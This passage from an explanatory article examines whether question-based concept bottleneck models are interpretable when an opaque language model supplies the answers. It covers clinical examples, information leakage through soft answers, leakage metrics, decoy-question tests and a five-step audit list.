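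## Whether the model is interpretable when its answers come from an opaque one

In the invented example, a doctor who receives the 62% readmission risk can see the three answers, their weights and the sum, but not how the language model got from the note to the answers. People on both sides of the debate over whether such a model is interpretable mostly agree on these facts. They disagree about whether someone can use an answer responsibly without knowing how the language model computed it.

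### Using an answer as a test result

Doctors already rely on laboratory analysers to measure potassium, though few could explain how the machines do it. They know what potassium is, what a normal result looks like, and that the laboratory checks the machine against samples of known concentration. If a result looks implausible, they repeat the test.

People can treat a question feature in much the same way. Whether the patient has a booked appointment doesn't depend on the language model, so an analyst can measure how often the model gets it wrong, and anyone with the note can look for the appointment. A doctor who finds it can change the answer from "no" to "yes" and see the predicted risk fall from 62% to 45%. Feng and colleagues argue that concept bottleneck models are in principle much safer for high-stakes use because people can audit and change the inputs.

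Unlike an analyser, which receives only a tube of blood, the answering model receives the whole note, including the doctor's worries about the patient. Its answer about heart failure can therefore depend on how ill the patient seems, which can't affect a potassium result.

A corrected answer may also move the prediction by the wrong amount, because the top model's weights allow for the answering model's usual errors. In the earlier heart failure example, a "yes" gave a readmission risk of 30%, although the true risk with heart failure was 40%. If a doctor confirms the diagnosis from the record, the model still gives 30%, because its input is the same "yes" whether or not someone has checked it.

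### When the hard judgement is inside the answer

The main objection is that the explanation doesn't cover how the language model reached its answers, which may be the most difficult part of the decision. McInerney and colleagues give an extreme example. To predict which patients will die in hospital, an analyst could ask "Is the patient at risk of death?" The answers would probably predict deaths well, but the top model would do little more than pass on the language model's forecast, and the reader would still have to work out what in the record led to it. The question about an enlarged heart may also help to predict death, but a reader can check its answer. McInerney and colleagues recommend asking about things that correlate with the outcome but are distinct from it.

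Many real questions fall between these two. For example, CHiLL asked whether the patient's condition was life-threatening. The founder scorecard's question "Expert in the start-up's field?" sounds factual, but some might say that judging expertise is most of an investor's job.

A question that restates the outcome also distorts the weights of the other questions. Suppose someone adds "Is this patient likely to come back soon?" to the readmission model. The language model has read about the patient's heart failure and living situation before it answers, so its answer already reflects both. The regression will then give less weight to the questions about those two factors, and a reader could conclude that they hardly matter.

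One way to find questions that the language model answers by forecasting the outcome is to fit the top model with each question alone. A question that achieves nearly the full accuracy by itself should be examined, although it may be legitimate. For example, a biopsy result predicts a cancer diagnosis almost perfectly, and anyone can check it. A more specific test is to ask the language model for the outcome directly and compare that forecast with its answers to the question. If its answers match the forecast better than they match a human's answers to the same question, they are probably forecasts too.

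### Answers that nobody checks

People may not check an answer even when doing so is easy. McInerney and colleagues warn that clinicians may not verify the model's answers and that unverified answers may still influence them, even after a warning that the model makes mistakes. They add that an explanation can make clinical sense even when the answers behind it are false for that patient. They therefore present CHiLL as research and say nobody should deploy it in its current form.

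Small error rates add up across questions, as they do along the path through a decision tree. If the language model answers eight questions about each patient with 95% accuracy on each, and the errors are independent, about 34% of patients will have at least one wrong answer. A doctor who never checks the answers will often read a clear explanation that is partly untrue.

Checking every answer would take away much of the time saved, but software can work out which answers would change the decision if they were wrong and mark those for checking. With a threshold of six yeses, a founder with exactly six drops off the shortlist if any one of them is wrong. A founder with eight drops off only if at least three are wrong.

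### Answers that reflect something else in the text

*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) reports a clear failure of answer faithfulness in clinical notes. Llama-70B was asked to determine patients' drug use without being given examples. Its false-positive rate for drug use was 66% on notes that recorded alcohol use and 29% on notes that did not. The rate was 61% on notes that recorded smoking and 30% on notes that did not.

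In a top model that uses these answers, the weight labelled "drug use" would partly be a weight on drinking and smoking. A doctor can catch a single error because the note doesn't mention drugs, but the pattern only shows up when someone compares error rates between groups of patients. Patients who drink may also differ in other ways that lead the language model to make errors. To test whether the words themselves cause the errors, the researchers also prepared versions of the notes without the mentions of alcohol and smoking.

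Including three worked examples in the prompt lowered the false-positive rate for smokers to 36%, compared with 18% for non-smokers. Training a smaller model, Llama-8B, on hospital notes lowered the rate for drinkers to 32%, compared with 12% for the others. Both remedies reduced errors, but the answers still depended on smoking or drinking, which wasn't part of the question.

Unfaithful answers can also affect the fitted weights. In CHiLL's readmission model, coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries) was one of the most important features when Flan-T5 supplied the answers, but not when the researchers used the real diagnosis codes. McInerney and colleagues suspect that Flan-T5 inferred this feature badly. A weight may also surprise an expert because the data contains a correlation that doesn't hold elsewhere or, less probably in their view, because the expert is mistaken.

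### How a fraction can carry hidden information

Soft answers are especially prone to leakage, meaning that they carry hidden hints about the outcome. Feng and colleagues give the example of asking whether a bird has a gray breast. A person would answer 0 for any bird without one. A model that gives soft answers might return 0.2 because the bird has a gray head or a blue breast, and that fraction gives an extra hint about the species.

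Suppose neither of two species has a gray breast, but one has a gray head. The soft answers to the question about a gray breast are 0.20 for the gray-headed species and 0.02 for the other. If the top model gives this question a weight of 20, the answers add 4.0 and 0.4 to the score. The difference of 3.6 multiplies the odds by about 37, enough to separate the two species almost by itself. The explanation would then attribute the separation to a gray breast, which neither species has.

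If someone sees that the bird has no gray breast and correctly changes 0.20 to 0, the change also deletes the information about the head, and the model may then name the wrong species.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leakage about the outcome from leakage about other concepts, such as the gray head. Its medical example is a model that recommends cancer treatment using features of a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks). Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy features don't cover. During training, the network may learn to encode signs of spread in its value for grade. A clinician who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons that have nothing to do with grade.

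They also show the process in a small simulation with two yes/no concepts, where the outcome is "yes" if either concept is present. When they trained the network with only a small penalty for getting the concepts wrong, its values for the first concept came to resemble the outcome more than the concept itself.

Researchers disagree about whether hard answers can leak. Parisini and colleagues say they can't, by definition, if the concept predictor is trained separately from the outcome predictor. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which hard answers did leak, though less than soft ones. The false reports of drug use suggest that hard answers can leak when the features are questions, because each was a plain "yes" that contained information about alcohol. A hard answer can carry only a little hidden information, but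 it can carry some whenever the errors follow a pattern.

### Measuring what the answers add to the truth

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as the information that the model's answers add about the outcome when the reference answers are already known:

leakage = H(outcome | reference answers) − H(outcome | reference answers and model answers)

H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the outcome. To estimate the leak, an analyst trains one classifier to predict the outcome from the reference answers and another to predict it from both sets of answers, then compares their average log loss on new cases. If the log loss is 0.60 with the reference answers alone and 0.55 with both, the model's answers leak 0.05 units of information. If the model's answers contained nothing beyond what the questions ask, adding them would not lower the log loss.

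The researchers tested this measure on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. The estimates generally fell when the true leakage fell, but they depended on the choice of classifier. Some were negative, although true leakage cannot be. A few hundred hospital notes with human answers would probably be enough to detect strong leakage but not weak.

### Predicting from irrelevant concepts

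Another test uses concepts that shouldn't help predict the outcome. If a model can still predict it from answers about those concepts, the answers must contain information beyond what the questions asked for.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, built a leakage score on this idea. They rank the concepts by how strongly the reference labels correlate with the outcome, starting with the weakest. They then fit two linear classifiers to the weakest concept, one using reference labels and one using the model's values, and measure the difference in F1. They repeat this with the two weakest concepts, then three, until all are included:

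leakage score = average of max(F1 from model values − F1 from reference labels, 0) / (1 − average F1 from reference labels)

A score of 0 means that the model's values never predict the outcome better than the reference labels do. The maximum is 1.

They compared networks that had learned concepts from people's labels with networks that had learned them from general-purpose image models. In one task, the networks used 39 attributes, such as hair colour, to predict whether a celebrity's photograph was labelled male or female. In the other, they used 112 attributes to tell apart 200 bird species. In the table, the label F1 measures how good the final predictions are, and the concept AUC measures how well the networks' concept values match people's labels.

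| Source of the concept labels | Faces: label F1 | Faces: concept AUC | Faces: leakage | Birds: label F1 | Birds: concept AUC | Birds: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Yes/no answers from LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Similarity scores from CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Objects detected by Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

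The second row is closest to a question-based system, because the researchers asked LLaVA, a model that reads images and text, whether each concept was present. On faces, the resulting network predicted as well as the one that had learned from people, but its concepts were much less accurate and its leakage score was close to the maximum. Comparing only the final predictions would not have revealed these differences.

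The network trained on human labels also leaked on faces, with a score of 0.41. Better labels therefore reduce the problem but don't remove it as long as the top model receives continuous values.

The low scores on birds don't rule out leakage, because the test counts only cases where the model's values predict the species better than the reference labels do. The reference labels for birds are very informative, so wrong values can help to predict the species and still score zero. The CLIP-based network, for example, has a leakage score of 0.01 but a concept AUC of only 0.25. Several of these AUCs are below 0.5, which on the usual scale would mean that the network ranks images backwards, so it is safer to compare the rows than to interpret the absolute values.

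Debole and colleagues also compared the image models' labels directly with people's. LLaVA's labels had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67 on faces, and Grounding DINO's had 0.97 and 0.90 on birds. The best of the three models had only 0.32 and 0.30 on computer-generated pictures of simple objects, perhaps because such pictures were rare in its training data. These models are small and old by current standards, and newer ones would probably label the images better.

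Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts with random strings of letters such as "yeoxs", and a model still classified more than 85% of photographs correctly in a task with 100 categories. Terms from Roman law worked just as well. If one linear layer turns an image's embedding into concept scores and another turns the scores into a prediction, the two combine into a single linear layer on the embedding. With enough concepts, their names therefore make no difference to accuracy. Tapli and colleagues recommend comparing relevant and irrelevant concepts as standard practice.

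### Shuffling the concepts

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, broke the link between concepts and images by giving each training image the concept labels of another image chosen at random. He then retrained each model and tested it on photographs in 100 categories, where guessing is right 1% of the time.

The accuracy of a model with hard concepts fell to 1.0%, as expected if it predicts from the concepts' meaning. A label-free model, which uses continuous scores based on CLIP, was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 64.8% when the labels were correctly matched, so the concepts' meaning had contributed nothing measurable to its accuracy.

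Park also simulated a user who corrects concepts in random order. The table shows how often each model was right after a given number of corrections, on tasks with 10 and 100 categories.

| Corrected concepts | 10 categories: hard | 10 categories: label-free | 100 categories: hard | 100 categories: label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 86.7% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| 10 | 87.4% | 85.1% | 62.6% | 64.0% |
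| 50 | 89.3% | 77.8% | 64.0% | 61.2% |

Corrections helped the hard model and harmed the label-free one, as in the example of the gray-headed bird. The "correct" values in this experiment came from CLIP, not from people, so the table shows how the models respond to changed values, not how much corrections from real users would help.

### Which of these results apply to text

The experiments by Debole, Tapli and Park all used images or artificial data. More importantly, unlike in most question-based systems, their concept values come from a network or layer that the researchers trained, in some designs together with the final prediction. This training could push information about the outcome into the concepts. An answering model that nobody has trained on the outcome can't learn to put that information into its answers. Feng and colleagues likewise say the risk is particularly severe when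 the concepts and the final prediction are trained jointly.

Leakage can still occur when an analyst selects questions by accuracy. If two wordings are equally faithful but one produces answers that vary with the severity of the illness, the analyst will end up choosing the leaky one. CHiLL's soft answers may have contained this kind of information.

Park's shuffling test suits the distilled QA embeddings, where small classifiers imitate a language model's answers. An analyst can train those classifiers on shuffled answers and see whether their outputs still predict an outcome. The test doesn't work on a system that asks a language model directly, because shuffling the finished table of answers would reduce any top model to chance, whether it leaked or not.

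For answers that come straight from a language model, decoy questions are a better test. An analyst could ask whether each hospital note mentions a sailing boat, along with twenty similar questions. The hard answers would nearly all be "no" and would predict nothing. If the soft answers predicted death in new patients clearly better than chance, they would have to contain information about something other than what the questions ask about.

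### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Any practical list of concepts will probably miss something important. For example, an animal classifier whose list omits scales will struggle to recognise reptiles. A model that uses only the listed concepts must then be inaccurate, and few people will use it.

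He proposes allowing "benign" leakage, in which the extra information makes up for what the concepts miss and stays separate from the part of the model that changes when a user corrects a concept. To encourage this, he adds a training penalty for wrong predictions made after all the concepts have been set to their correct values.

He tested the idea on birds, using only 22 concepts. One model used the concepts alone, and the other also had 500 unnamed numbers that it could learn to use for anything helpful. The model with the extra numbers identified 73.3% of birds correctly, against 47.6% for the concept-only model. Its concepts were about as accurate as the other model's, and it responded well to corrections. He then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two training runs of the concept-only model shared 4.5.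 Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

This is good evidence against the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage sometimes does this, because several of the leaky models he tested stopped responding to corrections until he added the penalty. He is right that "less interpretable" means little until somebody defines it in a way an experiment can test.

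His evidence that the leaky model is just as interpretable is weaker. The five largest weights may belong to named concepts while 500 small ones together decide many cases. The gap of almost 26 percentage points in accuracy suggests that the small weights often do. He replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that experts' explanations are often partial too. This is reasonable if the reader knows which part is missing. In Parisini's cancer example, the clinician doesn't know, because the signs of spread are hidden under the name "tumour grade".

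Question-based models can keep the extra information in a separate column. Feng and colleagues did something similar when they kept the hospital's old readmission score as an input alongside the new questions. Suppose a patient's score is 1.4, with 0.5 from the questions and 0.9 from an opaque model's score. The reader can see that the questions explain only about a third of the total. Extra information carried by the fractions in soft answers may also improve accuracy, but the reader can't see how much of the score comes from it.

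### Choosing between hard and soft answers

Someone who wants a readable model should therefore start with hard answers, which a reader can check against the text. The loss in accuracy was large enough in CHiLL to matter in a hospital, but it was only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points in Park's main experiments on three image datasets.

An analyst can fit the top model's weights to hard answers and still use the fractions to decide which answers a person should check, starting with those whose fractions are near 0.5.

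An analyst can also average the predictions for "yes" and "no", weighted by the soft answer, as in a decision tree that follows both branches. The soft answer still affects the prediction, but the fitting procedure uses only hard answers, so it can't exploit small differences between soft answers by giving them a huge weight. A reader can understand the averaged prediction as reflecting doubt about a fact.

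### Opening the answering model instead

The debate would matter less if researchers could trace how a language model arrives at a "yes". This was the long-term aim of the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. But in December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating specific unwanted behaviours. For now, a hospital has to judge the answers by checking them against the notes.

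A quotation from the note is more useful than the language model's explanation of its answer, which is more text from the same opaque system. The quotation may not be what caused the answer, but a reader can check whether it supports the answer.

### Whether people catch the errors

The argument for question features depends on how people use them, which leakage scores can't measure. A model may pass every test and still mislead a doctor who reads the answers too quickly.

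The clinical studies offer some indirect evidence. The radiologist who found a wrong label in CHiLL was one of the researchers and had written the questions himself. The clinicians who rated BC-LLM's features judged whether the features were sensible, not whether the answers were correct. Neuse and colleagues came closer to normal use by having junior doctors and students correct a model's output, but the task was to get the facts right, and there was no prediction to explain.

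Most research on corrections uses a simulated user who is always right. Park also tested users who make mistakes. On the task with ten categories, a hard model trained from scratch was 68.8% accurate before any corrections. Its accuracy, averaged over the whole process of correcting concepts one by one, was 81.9% when every correction was right and 75.1% when one in ten was wrong. When one in five was wrong, it fell to 66.6%, lower than with no corrections.

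A direct test would give doctors real cases with some wrong answers planted in them. One group would see only the predicted risk, another would also see the answers and weights, and a third would see supporting quotations as well. The researchers would measure how many planted errors each group found, how well its members could predict the effect of changing an answer, and how good their final decisions were. They should also record the time taken, since a doctor with an hour per patient could find most errors without any model. A fourth group could use a language model that predicts the outcome directly and gives its reasons in prose, which is the most likely alternative in practice.

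### An audit list

Anyone who wants to call a question-based model interpretable can check it in five steps:

1. Look for restated outcomes. Fit the top model with each question alone, and compare the answers with the language model's direct forecast of the outcome. Remove or rewrite any question that mostly repeats the forecast.
2. Have the people who write the reference answers point to the passage that settles each one. If they can't find one, readers won't be able to check the answer either.
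3. Test for leakage. Compare error rates between groups of texts, such as notes that do and don't mention alcohol. If the model uses soft answers, add decoy questions and see whether they predict the outcome.
4. Replace the model's answers with human answers for a few hundred texts, and compare the AUCs. If correct answers make the predictions clearly worse, the top model was using something other than the questions' meaning. The probabilities themselves may shift for a harmless reason, because the weights allow for errors that are no longer there.
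5. Count the questions that a person must read to understand one prediction, and time someone doing it with the text at hand. Eight questions about a short profile are manageable, but several hundred are not, however clear each one is.
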